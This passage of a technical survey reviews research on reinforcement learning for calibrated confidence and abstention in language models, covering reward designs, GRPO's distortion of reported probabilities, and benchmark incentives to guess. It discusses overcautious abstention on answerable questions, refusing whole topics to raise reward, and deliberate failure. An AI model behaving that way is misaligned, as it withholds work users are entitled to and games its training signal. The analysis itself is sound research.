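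| RLCR | no | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR | yes | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Most of the improvement comes from the reward. Writing the analysis helps a little under either reward and more than doubles the length of the response on HotpotQA. However, the RLCR model in the third row wrote analyses throughout its training. The comparison shows that the model can do without them at test time, but not whether it could have learned as much without ever writing them.

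A further test suggests that the analyses add little for a capable classifier. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers of three sizes to judge answers, using either ordinary solutions or RLCR outputs with the confidence removed. The analyses helped the classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, both kinds performed about equally well, presumably because the larger classifier could find a solution's weak points by itself.

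Damani and colleagues also tried training the confidence after the answer. Starting from the model already trained on correctness, they applied the Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC reached only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. This is not clear evidence for training both together, because Bani-Harouni and colleagues did very well on TriviaQA by training the confidence alone, starting from a model that had not first been trained on correctness. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model trained on correctness may be a poor starting point because its outputs have become less varied.

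### Voting with confidence

Stated confidence can also weight a majority vote among several sampled answers. Suppose three samples answer A at 30% confidence each and two answer B at 80% each. A plain majority vote picks A, but a weighted vote picks B, by 1.6 to 0.9.

Damani and colleagues tested the weighted vote on the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model. Averaged over seven datasets, it was more accurate than a plain majority vote, picking the single most confident answer, or weighting the votes by the probability of the generated text. They published these results as curves without exact figures. Sampling several analyses of one fixed answer and averaging the confidences improved the Brier score only modestly, because the model tended to give similar numbers each time.

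### Other models and an independent re-run

In their ICLR 2026 abstract, Damani and colleagues write that RLCR improves calibration "with no loss in accuracy". They repeated the HotpotQA experiment with OLMo-2-7B, from a different model family, and with the newer Qwen3-8B. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained their own RLCR models as a baseline for a new method. The table shows all eight comparisons, with the result of training on correctness alone before each arrow and the RLCR result after it.

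| Source | Model and training task | Accuracy, training domain | ECE | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0 → 62.1 | 0.37 → 0.03 | 53.9 → 56.2 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9 → 72.7 | 0.26 → 0.10 | 52.5 → 50.9 | 0.49 → 0.25 |
| | OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7 → 61.3 | 0.38 → 0.09 | 50.8 → 49.3 | 0.48 → 0.20 |
| | Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7 → 61.8 | 0.36 → 0.23 | 65.5 → 65.6 | 0.29 → 0.17 |
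| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9 → 54.8 | 0.40 → 0.22 | 47.6 → 46.0 | 0.50 → 0.20 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 56.3 → 54.7 | 0.43 → 0.07 | 39.5 → 43.6 | 0.60 → 0.20 |
| | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6 → 66.0 | 0.32 → 0.16 | 47.2 → 51.0 | 0.48 → 0.22 |
| | Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5 → 52.1 | 0.35 → 0.29 | 40.5 → 42.1 | 0.53 → 0.28 |

Calibration improved in every row, so this is the most secure of these results. The gains were uneven on the training domain, though, and Qwen3-8B still had an ECE of 0.23 on HotpotQA.

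Accuracy in the training domain was slightly lower in all eight rows. Most of these differences are too small to mean much individually, but together they suggest a real loss, usually of two points or less. Llama's 7.4-point drop probably overstates its loss, because five of those points come from a competition set with only 40 problems, which counts as much in the average as sets with a thousand. On unfamiliar tasks, accuracy rose in five rows and fell in three.

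These models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and those that Tan and colleagues trained were smaller. The tests consist almost entirely of questions with short answers that a program or another model can check. These experiments can't show how well the results carry over to much larger models or to long answers.

### A second confidence, for the reasoning

Lee and Lee built RL-ARC to reduce both the loss of accuracy and the overconfidence that remains on unfamiliar tasks. Their model states two confidences, *a* for its answer and *r* for the reasoning behind it. The reward is the RLCR reward minus a penalty:

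0.4 × (a − r)² if the answer is right

0.15 × r² if the answer is wrong

The first penalty discourages high confidence in an answer when confidence in the reasoning is low. The second discourages confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

Qwen2.5-7B got 56.5% of the mathematics questions right with RL-ARC, compared with 54.8% with RLCR. Llama-8B got 56.7% right with RL-ARC, compared with 52.1% with RLCR. On unfamiliar tasks, ECE fell from 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.22 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.28 to 0.19 for Llama-8B.

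It is less clear what caused these gains. Both penalties depend only on whether the answer was right, so the reward doesn't check the reasoning. The reward is also no longer proper. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model maximises its expected reward by stating about 67% confidence in the answer and 58% in the reasoning. This slight push towards underconfidence would help an overconfident model even if it had learned nothing about its reasoning.

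An ablation is consistent with this. When Lee and Lee kept only the penalty for wrong answers, ECE on unfamiliar tasks fell to 0.15, lower than with both penalties. With only that penalty, the best policy is to always state zero confidence in the reasoning and the true probability that the answer is correct, so the confidence in the reasoning should carry no information. Perhaps learning to state low confidence in its reasoning made the model more willing to state low confidence in its answers.

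As a control on Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and Lee also shuffled the RL-ARC model's confidences randomly among its answers. On unfamiliar tasks, ECE was 0.19 with shuffled confidences and 0.16 with the real ones, compared with 0.50 for training on correctness alone. They correctly conclude that the spread of the confidences cannot account for the whole gain, but it accounts for most of it. The model's AUROC of 0.54 on these tasks is consistent with this. Training on mathematics taught the model to be less confident in general, but it learned very little about which answers on unfamiliar tasks were likely to be wrong.

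### Several answers, each with a probability

A single confidence score shows how much to doubt an answer but gives no alternatives. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* extends RLCR to several answers. Qwen3-8B writes three different answers in one response and gives each a confidence score. It earns 1 for each correct answer, minus the average Brier loss over the three. If it repeats an answer, it loses the whole reward.

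The experiments covered DDXPlus, a medical dataset in which several diagnoses can fit a patient's symptoms; a version of HotpotQA with at least one supporting paragraph always missing; and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The table compares ordinary RLCR with the three-answer version. Accuracy and ECE are for the top answer, while token counts are for three answers, which the ordinary model has to produce in three separate responses.

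| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 55% → 43% | 0.02 → 0.01 | 1,378 → 510 |
| HotpotQA, paragraphs missing | 17% → 19% | 0.13 → 0.31 | 1,782 → 622 |
| MBPP | 27% → 48% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 518 → 251 |

The three-answer model takes much less compute to run than repeated sampling, and its answers are more varied. On DDXPlus, its first diagnosis was right less often, but its three diagnoses together included more of the correct ones.

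Calibration on HotpotQA became much worse. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* traces this to the model's strong tendency to make its three confidences add up to 100%, as if one of the answers had to be right, when only 27% of its sets of answers contained the right one. The reward allowed a lower total and would have been higher for it. Training could in principle have overcome this tendency, but the model did not explore low totals enough for that to happen.

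## How the training algorithm distorts reported probabilities

A strictly proper reward can still produce wrong probabilities, because the training algorithm transforms the reward before using it to update the model. GRPO rescales rewards by dividing by the group's standard deviation, which can push a model that should report 70% towards 99%. The effect is easiest to see in forecasting, where each event has a single outcome.

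### What one outcome can teach

Suppose a model forecasts whether a bill will pass by June, and the evidence supports a probability of 70%. Under the Brier score, forecasting 90% instead of 70% improves the model's score by 0.08 if the bill passes and worsens it by 0.32 if the bill fails. Over many events with similar evidence, forecasting 70% scores better by an average of 0.04.

Scoring a forecast against a single random outcome makes the training signal noisy but doesn't change which report is best, though systematic errors in recording outcomes would. The difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so it takes roughly 80 such events for the average difference to reach two standard errors. Sampling more forecasts of the same event doesn't reduce this noise, because they are all scored against the same outcome.

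Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained an agent to forecast each event on several dates. On each date it searches a news archive that stops at that date, reads articles, runs calculations and gives a probability for every possible outcome. Each forecast is scored against the eventual outcome. They prove that this scoring is still proper as long as the archive doesn't leak the result. The expected score on each date is highest when the agent reports the probability that its evidence supports, and expected scores can be added even if the outcomes aren't independent.

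### Why the division favours extreme reports

Suppose GRPO samples a group of forecasts for the bill, half at 70% and half at 90%. The table shows the advantage of the 90% forecasts under the Brier reward.

| | Bill passes (70% chance) | Bill fails (30% chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtracted only | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Also divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

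Without the division, training correctly discourages 90%, because the large loss when the bill fails outweighs the frequent small gains when it passes. The division puts the loss and the gains on the same scale, so the best report depends only on which outcome is more common. That report is an extreme, as it is under absolute error.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derived the general case. Let f(q) and g(q) be, as before, the rewards for reporting q, here when the event does and doesn't happen. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average rewards of the model's reports in those two cases, and σ₁ and σ₀ their standard deviations. For large groups, the expected advantage of q is approximately

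p (f(q) − μ₁) / σ₁ + (1 − p) (g(q) − μ₀) / σ₀

The true advantage is the same expression without σ₁ and σ₀. When the reports are spread evenly over the scale, the two standard deviations are equal and dividing by them does no harm. As the reports gather above 50%, σ₀ exceeds σ₁, which shrinks the penalty for overconfidence.

The size of the push follows from the condition for a proper rule, p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0. If the reports cluster tightly around some value c, this condition makes σ₀/σ₁ equal to c/(1 − c). The update then favours a report whose odds equal the odds of p times the odds of c. If p is 70%, reports clustered at 50% move towards 70%, as they should. But reports clustered at 70% move towards 84%, those at 84% towards 93%, and so on towards 100%. This holds for every strictly proper rule, which supports Bereket and Leskovec's conjecture that the problem isn't specific to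 the log score.

The experiments trained only with the log score, on two tasks. The first was a simulation with 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of "yes". In place of a language model, it used a table of probabilities over 99 possible reports for each category. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity in human cells would strongly affect a given pattern of gene expression, and real CRISPR experiments supplied the outcomes. The comparison included PPO and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other samples in the group from each sample's reward and doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

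| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | AUROC, simulation | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

In the simulation, GRPO training pushed the reported probability to 99% for every category with a true chance above 50% and to 1% for every category below it. This also explains the lower AUROC, since categories with true chances of 60% and 95% got the same report. Monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Accuracy hardly differed between the algorithms (about 75% in the simulation and 67–68% on genes), because reports of 70% and 99% are both above 50% and so count as the same prediction.

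The gene result may overstate how much GRPO distorts probabilities in practice. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated GRPO at the same late point in training as the version without the division, although GRPO's reward on validation data had begun to fall early. Stopping training when that reward began to fall would probably have given a less distorted model.

### Flattened and shifted forecasts

With more than two outcomes, the distortion need not be overconfidence. Ye and colleagues show that, for large groups with the same evidence, the division replaces the true probability of each outcome with

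true probability / (σ for that outcome + ε)

rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here σ is the standard deviation of the sampled forecasts' scores if that outcome occurs, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the favourite's σ is half that of the others, the target becomes 67%, 20% and 13%, which is too sharp. If the favourite's σ is twice that of the others, the target becomes 33%, 40% and 27%, which is flatter and has a different favourite. Flattening can also occur temporarily with two outcomes. For example, reports clustered at 30% when the true probability is 70% move towards 50%, and once they pass it, the target overshoots.

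In the actual training runs, Ye and colleagues saw only sharpening. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, with and without the division, and compared the results after the same number of steps. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors over all outcomes, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Under a log reward, the score was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse. Under a Brier reward, the scores were 0.763 and 0.673, but about half of that gap came from badly formatted output. The run with the division produced 121 unusable forecasts out of 3,188, and each received the worst possible score. Accuracy did not differ significantly in either pair of runs.

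Earlier forecasting work had already dropped the division, including *Outcome-based reinforcement learning to predict the future* (Turtel and colleagues, 2025), which Ye and colleagues cite. The full AlphaBet training, which also omitted the division, used 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, all with forecast dates after the model's release. On 230 later events, it raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5% and lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. Training on only one date per event lowered the Brier score to 0.668.

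One experiment tested where the gain came from by giving the articles each agent had collected to several models that could not search. AlphaBet's articles improved a given model's Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016. When the articles were kept the same, replacing the untrained model with the trained one improved the score by about 0.06. Most of the gain therefore came from being better at turning evidence into probabilities. The market's forecasts still had a clearly better log score.

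There is less reason to remove GRPO's division by the standard deviation when a model states confidence in its own answers. GRPO grades each sampled answer separately, so a group can contain both right and wrong answers. Dividing all their rewards by the same standard deviation then mainly changes how much each question counts. But if the model gives the same answer every time, the whole group is right or wrong together, and the bias seen in forecasting comes back. Damani and colleagues avoided this bias by leaving out the division, although they did so for another reason.

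### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

Ma and colleagues attribute the problem to training answers and confidence with a single reward. They consider an overconfident model that is, on average, more confident in its right responses than in its wrong ones. Training can lower the model's average confidence by making confident responses rarer, but this disproportionately removes right responses. They conclude that the gradient that improves calibration always points partly against the one that improves accuracy.

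The proof omits a term because it differentiates the calibration loss only with respect to confidence, as if accuracy were fixed. The loss compares average confidence with the model's accuracy, so higher accuracy also narrows the gap for an overconfident model. In the proof, the conflict is proportional to the covariance between correctness and confidence. If the loss depends only on the size of the gap, the missing term subtracts the variance of correctness from that covariance. This variance is p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy, and the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between average confidence in right and wrong responses. Since that difference can't exceed 1, the covariance minus the variance is never positive, and the complete gradients never conflict in the sense of the proof.

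Without the Brier term in the RLCR reward, a right answer would earn 1 more than a wrong one. With it, the difference is 2q, where q is the model's stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81, a difference of 1.8. Accuracy might suffer on hard problems, where a model that honestly states 10% confidence earns only 0.2 more for a right answer than a wrong one and so may learn slowly from its rare successes.

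### Separate rewards for separate tokens

Training can use separate rewards for the answer and the reported confidence. In Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. GRPO computes one advantage from correctness and another from the confidence reward. A mask applies the correctness advantage only to the tokens before the marker and the confidence advantage only to those after it. The two parts still share the network's weights, so training one can still affect the other.

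They compared DCPO with their own runs of GRPO and RLCR. The table gives averages over five mathematics sets.

| Model | Accuracy: GRPO | Accuracy: RLCR | Accuracy: DCPO | ECE: RLCR | ECE: DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.3% | 59.8% | 64.5% | 0.140 | 0.135 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.1% | 10.6% | 14.1% | 0.334 | 0.315 |

DCPO's advantage over RLCR is mainly in accuracy. The evidence for this is weaker for Qwen3-8B on the five sets, because four are competitions with only a few dozen problems each, and the two models tied at 90.2% on the much larger MATH-500. Llama's results are stronger evidence, since it got 36.5% of the MATH set right with DCPO and 28.8% with RLCR. On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, Qwen3-8B got 31.4% right with DCPO and 26.7% with RLCR, at almost the same ECE.

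When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and its ECE doubled to 0.258. The drop in accuracy supports masking. Sharing a reward can't by itself explain the rise in ECE, because RLCR also uses a single reward and reached an ECE of 0.139.

### Testing the absolute-difference reward

DCPO's confidence reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. Tan and colleagues' objection that this isn't proper would be decisive if the target were a single right-or-wrong grade, but DCPO uses a smoothed one:

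target = ½ × (share of the eight sampled answers that are right) + ½ × (1 if this answer is right, 0 if wrong)

The best report is again the median of the target. Suppose each of the eight answers has an independent chance p of being right, and the model knows p but not which answers are right. The best reports are then as follows.

| True chance p | Target: this answer's grade | Target: share of eight | DCPO's target |
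|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 70% | 100% | 75% | 81% |
| 80% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 100% | 87.5% | 94% |

Smoothing removes much of the bias, but DCPO's target still rewards overconfidence of 4 to 15 points in these cases. Smoothing does nothing if a model gives the same answer all eight times, because the share is 0 or 1, like the grade, and the best report is 100% whenever p exceeds one half. So Tan and colleagues are right, and the bias is worst for errors the model makes consistently. Squaring the difference would fix the examples in the table, because the best report would become the target's mean, which is p. Ma and colleagues' theorem about optimal confidence assumes a strictly proper rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they used.

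But in their experiments, the bias mattered less than this analysis suggests. ECE was 0.138 when the target was the grade alone, close to DCPO's 0.128, and 0.209 when the target was the share alone, which has the least biased incentive. DCPO's confidences also covered a wide range, while the RLCR model's were mostly near the extremes, the opposite of what the two rewards should produce at their optima. Training lasted only about 120 steps, so these models may have been far from either optimum.

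Masking doesn't guarantee useful confidence either. When Damani and colleagues trained the confidence after the answer, masking kept accuracy intact, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for ordinary RLCR. DCPO reached an AUROC of 0.86 on MATH-500, compared with 0.78 for Ma and colleagues' RLCR model. Timing likely explains part of the difference, since DCPO trains confidence alongside answers from the start. But the experiments also used different models, data and confidence rewards, so they can't isolate the effect of timing.

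## Rewards for saying "I don't know"

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Training then rewards it for declining at the right times, so it only has to judge whether its chance of being right is above a threshold set by the reward, rather than estimate that chance exactly.

### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

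p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p exceeds t, so t is the threshold for answering. A threshold of 75% needs a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. A penalty of λ sets the threshold at λ/(1 + λ).

For any three rewards, the threshold is (abstention − wrong) / (right − wrong). It is one half when right answers, abstentions and wrong answers earn 1, 0 and −1, and also when they earn 1, 0.5 and 0. Halving each reward in the first set and adding 0.5 gives the second, so GRPO computes the same advantages from both.

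GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also cancel the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose half of a group abstains and the other half gives one identical answer. If the answer is right, answering has an advantage of +1 and abstaining has −1. If it is wrong, answering has −1 and abstaining has +1, whether the penalty is 1 or 10. Training then favors answering whenever the probability of being right exceeds 50%, although a penalty of 10 should put the threshold at 91%. The penalty keeps its effect when the answers in a group vary.

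### Why benchmarks reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compared language models to students who guess on hard exam questions instead of admitting uncertainty, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Their *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), attributes much of the problem to how models are evaluated. Accuracy gives no credit for abstaining, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero. Because developers choose data, training methods and models by benchmark scores, accuracy benchmarks favour guessing even if no training step uses a correctness reward. Of ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

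On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes first. But if a correct answer earned one point, an error lost one and declining scored zero, GPT-5-mini would lead, with −4.8 points per hundred questions to o4-mini's −56.2.

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks but stating in each question how errors and abstentions are scored, which they call an open rubric. This would set the confidence threshold for answering, which OpenAI's guidelines leave vague. The guidelines rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, and any threshold between 0 and 1 fits that ranking. A stated rubric also stops caution from lowering a model's accuracy score. When told that only right answers counted and asked for a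 best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

They then tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. In the table, each arrow points from the result without the safeguard to the result with it. Scores in the last two columns include a one-point penalty for each error.

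| Model | Accuracy | Score, penalty not stated | Score, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy. It improves scores when wrong answers are penalized, even if the question doesn't mention the penalty, so the case for the safeguard depends more on applying the penalty than on stating it. Stating the penalty did improve every model's score without the safeguard, though. Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard does better under a stated penalty of zero, but for that test they changed the safeguard so that the model had to pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

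They concede that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves no room for a hedged guess.

Stating the penalty may not be enough to change what models do. The four models in the table abstained more at higher thresholds, but without the safeguard all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than declining every question. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found even less response when they told 11 models about penalties of up to 100 on school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. The different questions may explain part of the weaker response, since a missing fact is probably easier to notice than a mistake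 in reasoning.

### One confidence report covers every threshold

A single confidence threshold doesn't suit every question, because some mistakes do more harm than others. If a model states its confidence, users can choose their own threshold, perhaps accepting answers above 60% for trivia but only those above 95% for a drug dose. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first told a model its threshold in the prompt, but the model failed to adapt to it. They then used the abstention payoff to derive a reward for a model that states its confidence.

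The derivation is simplest with rewards of 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which again set the threshold at t. The model gives an answer and a confidence q. At every threshold up to q, the answer counts. At every higher threshold, the response counts as an abstention. Averaging the payoff over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

q + (1 − q²)/2 if the answer is right

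(1 − q²)/2 if the answer is wrong

Subtracting one half from both and doubling them gives 2q − q² and −q². This is the RLCR reward of Damani and colleagues.

The derivation also shows why a model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. If p is 70% and the model reports q = 90%, it makes the right decision at every threshold below 70% or above 90%. Between 70% and 90%, it answers when it should abstain, and the expected loss rises from 0 at 70% to 0.2 at 90%. The average loss over all thresholds is 0.02, and doubling it gives 0.04, or (q − p)².

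A model also gains nothing by failing on purpose. If it makes the best decision at threshold t, it earns the larger of p and t, which never falls as p rises. Conversely, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves that if a smooth reward on an answer and its confidence never favours dishonesty or deliberate failure, it is a weighted average of these threshold rewards, plus at most a fixed bonus for being right.

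The weights on the thresholds determine which errors matter most. The penalty version of the payoff uses the same thresholds but multiplies the stakes at each threshold t by 1/(1 − t), so high thresholds count for more. Averaging it evenly across thresholds gives the Brier–log hybrid, which is harsher on overconfidence because of this extra weight.

Wu and colleagues also tried weights that emphasise thresholds near 0 and 1 but exclude those below ε and above 1 − ε. This gives a version of the log score that doesn't reward deliberate failure. If ε is 0.01, an honest attempt with 50% confidence scores about 0.35 on average, while a nonsense answer given with the lowest confidence scores 0.

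A single threshold teaches a model little about degrees of confidence. If a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1, a model maximizes its average reward by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. These rewards don't train it to distinguish 55% from 99%. Even near the threshold it learns slowly, because answering with a 45% chance of being right scores only 0.1 less on average than saying "I don't know".

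Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and measured how much its ratio of right to wrong answers improved when it could say "I don't know" instead of always answering. Across all confidence thresholds for answering, the improvement on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, was 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. The measure compares each model with its own results when it always answers, so a weak model can score well by recognising which of its answers are wrong.

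In theory, then, a confidence report makes separate models for separate thresholds unnecessary. But when Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on mathematics, their abstaining models matched an RLCR-style model when errors carried no penalty and scored higher when they did, especially when the penalty was large. Small errors in confidence hurt the score at high thresholds. With a penalty of 10, a user who accepts every answer marked 95% loses points if only 85% of them are right.

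### What training achieved

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained other models with a reward that treated abstentions as errors. They tested the models on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives the average percentages of questions that each model got right, got wrong and declined, with and without retrieved documents.

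| Model | Before training | Abstaining counts as an error | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, documents | 38 / 54 / 8 | 52 / 48 / 0 | 44 / 19 / 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no documents | 32 / 53 / 15 | 37 / 63 / 0 | 31 / 21 / 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, documents | 39 / 47 / 15 | 48 / 50 / 2 | 38 / 15 / 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 23 / 61 / 16 | 29 / 71 / 1 | 19 / 13 / 69 |

Compared with treating abstentions as errors, TruthRL lowered Llama's error rate with documents by 29 percentage points and its rate of right answers by 8. About one in five of the added abstentions replaced a right answer, which is well within what a threshold of one half allows. The balance was worse on MuSiQue, the hardest set, where each question takes several steps. With documents, Llama answered 31% of those questions and slightly fewer than half of its answers were right, so it would have scored better by abstaining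 on every question.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining and concluded that 0 works best. Their main measure, accuracy minus the error rate, favours that choice because it scores responses in the same way as the reward that gives 0 for abstaining. If the evaluation also gave 0.5 for abstaining, the model trained with 0.5 would score higher on CRAG than the model trained with 0, by 51.6 to 49.2.

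In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the abstention reward more widely, again with 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance exam questions. The cells again show the percentages right, wrong and declined.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
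| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the trend is clear. Qwen's errors fell steadily as the reward rose, while Granite went from answering nearly everything to answering nothing. The first row is expected from the payoff, since a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time and abstaining at that threshold can't beat guessing.

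Mohamadi and colleagues' method, reinforced hesitation, keeps the abstention reward at 0 and varies the penalty for errors. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The results for Qwen3.5-4B on the harder levels of the MATH set show the downside of each increase in the penalty.

| Penalty | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
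| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | 91% | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 avoided about five errors for every right answer lost. Raising it from 1 to 10 lost about seven right answers for every error avoided. The second increase is therefore worthwhile only if an error does more than about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

They also trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 brought errors below 2% during training, and the models declined to answer 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. At a penalty of 20, the model declined every puzzle.

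### Declining questions the model could have answered

A model earns the same reward for abstaining whether it worked on the question and remained unsure or declined without trying. Wu and colleagues therefore require the share of declined questions that the model could have answered correctly to stay below the threshold. The condition applies to the average, so a model can meet it and still decline many questions it could answer.

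A model can raise its score by refusing whole topics. Suppose it has a 75% chance of being right on half of its chemistry questions and a 5% chance on the other half, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering every question earns −0.2 per question on average, because the model gets only 40% right. Declining them all earns 0, and answering only the easier half earns 0.25. The model therefore scores highest if it learns to tell the easier questions from the harder ones, but it can also improve its score by learning only to recognise chemistry questions and decline them.

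A direct way to measure unnecessary abstention is to make the model answer the questions it would decline. Kalai and colleagues' results for GPT-5-mini allow an estimate. When given a rubric with instructions to guess, the model answered 61.7 more questions in every hundred and got 5.8 more right. It was right on only about 9% of the additional questions, so its earlier abstentions on them were mostly justified.

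On the logic puzzles, by contrast, repeating the question removed almost all the abstentions. The model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 1 declined 19.5% of the puzzles at first, but only 0.5% when they asked again after each abstention, up to 64 times in all. Its right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, so nearly four-fifths of the recovered answers were right. The first abstention may still have been honest, because the model's reasoning on that attempt may have led nowhere, but the puzzle was often within the model's ability. The model also can't have been following a fixed rule about how the puzzle looked, since it later answered the same puzzle.

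In Jha and colleagues' mathematics experiment, training Granite to abstain reduced its right answers more than its wrong ones. The model almost never said "I don't know" on open-ended problems, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reinforce. With an abstention reward of −0.25, it got 66% right and 34% wrong, and never abstained. The researchers then tried first training it to imitate data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the reference answers. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, this version got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%.

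The paper describes this as halving the errors for a loss of about 10 points of accuracy, which is true relative to the untrained model. Compared with the model that had only reinforcement learning, its rate of right answers was 31 points lower and its error rate only 8 points lower. Under the reward it was trained on, it scored −10.5 per hundred questions, while the model that never abstained would have scored 32. It had learned from the random labels to abstain regardless of difficulty, and reinforcement learning didn't correct this.

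TruthRL also led to some abstentions that the reward doesn't justify. Llama declined to answer 14.6% of CRAG's comparison questions, such as which of two things is larger, even though a random guess meets the threshold of one half for answering. The abstentions did little harm overall, since Llama's error rate on these questions fell from 39.8% to 16.5% and its accuracy rose by about 19 points.

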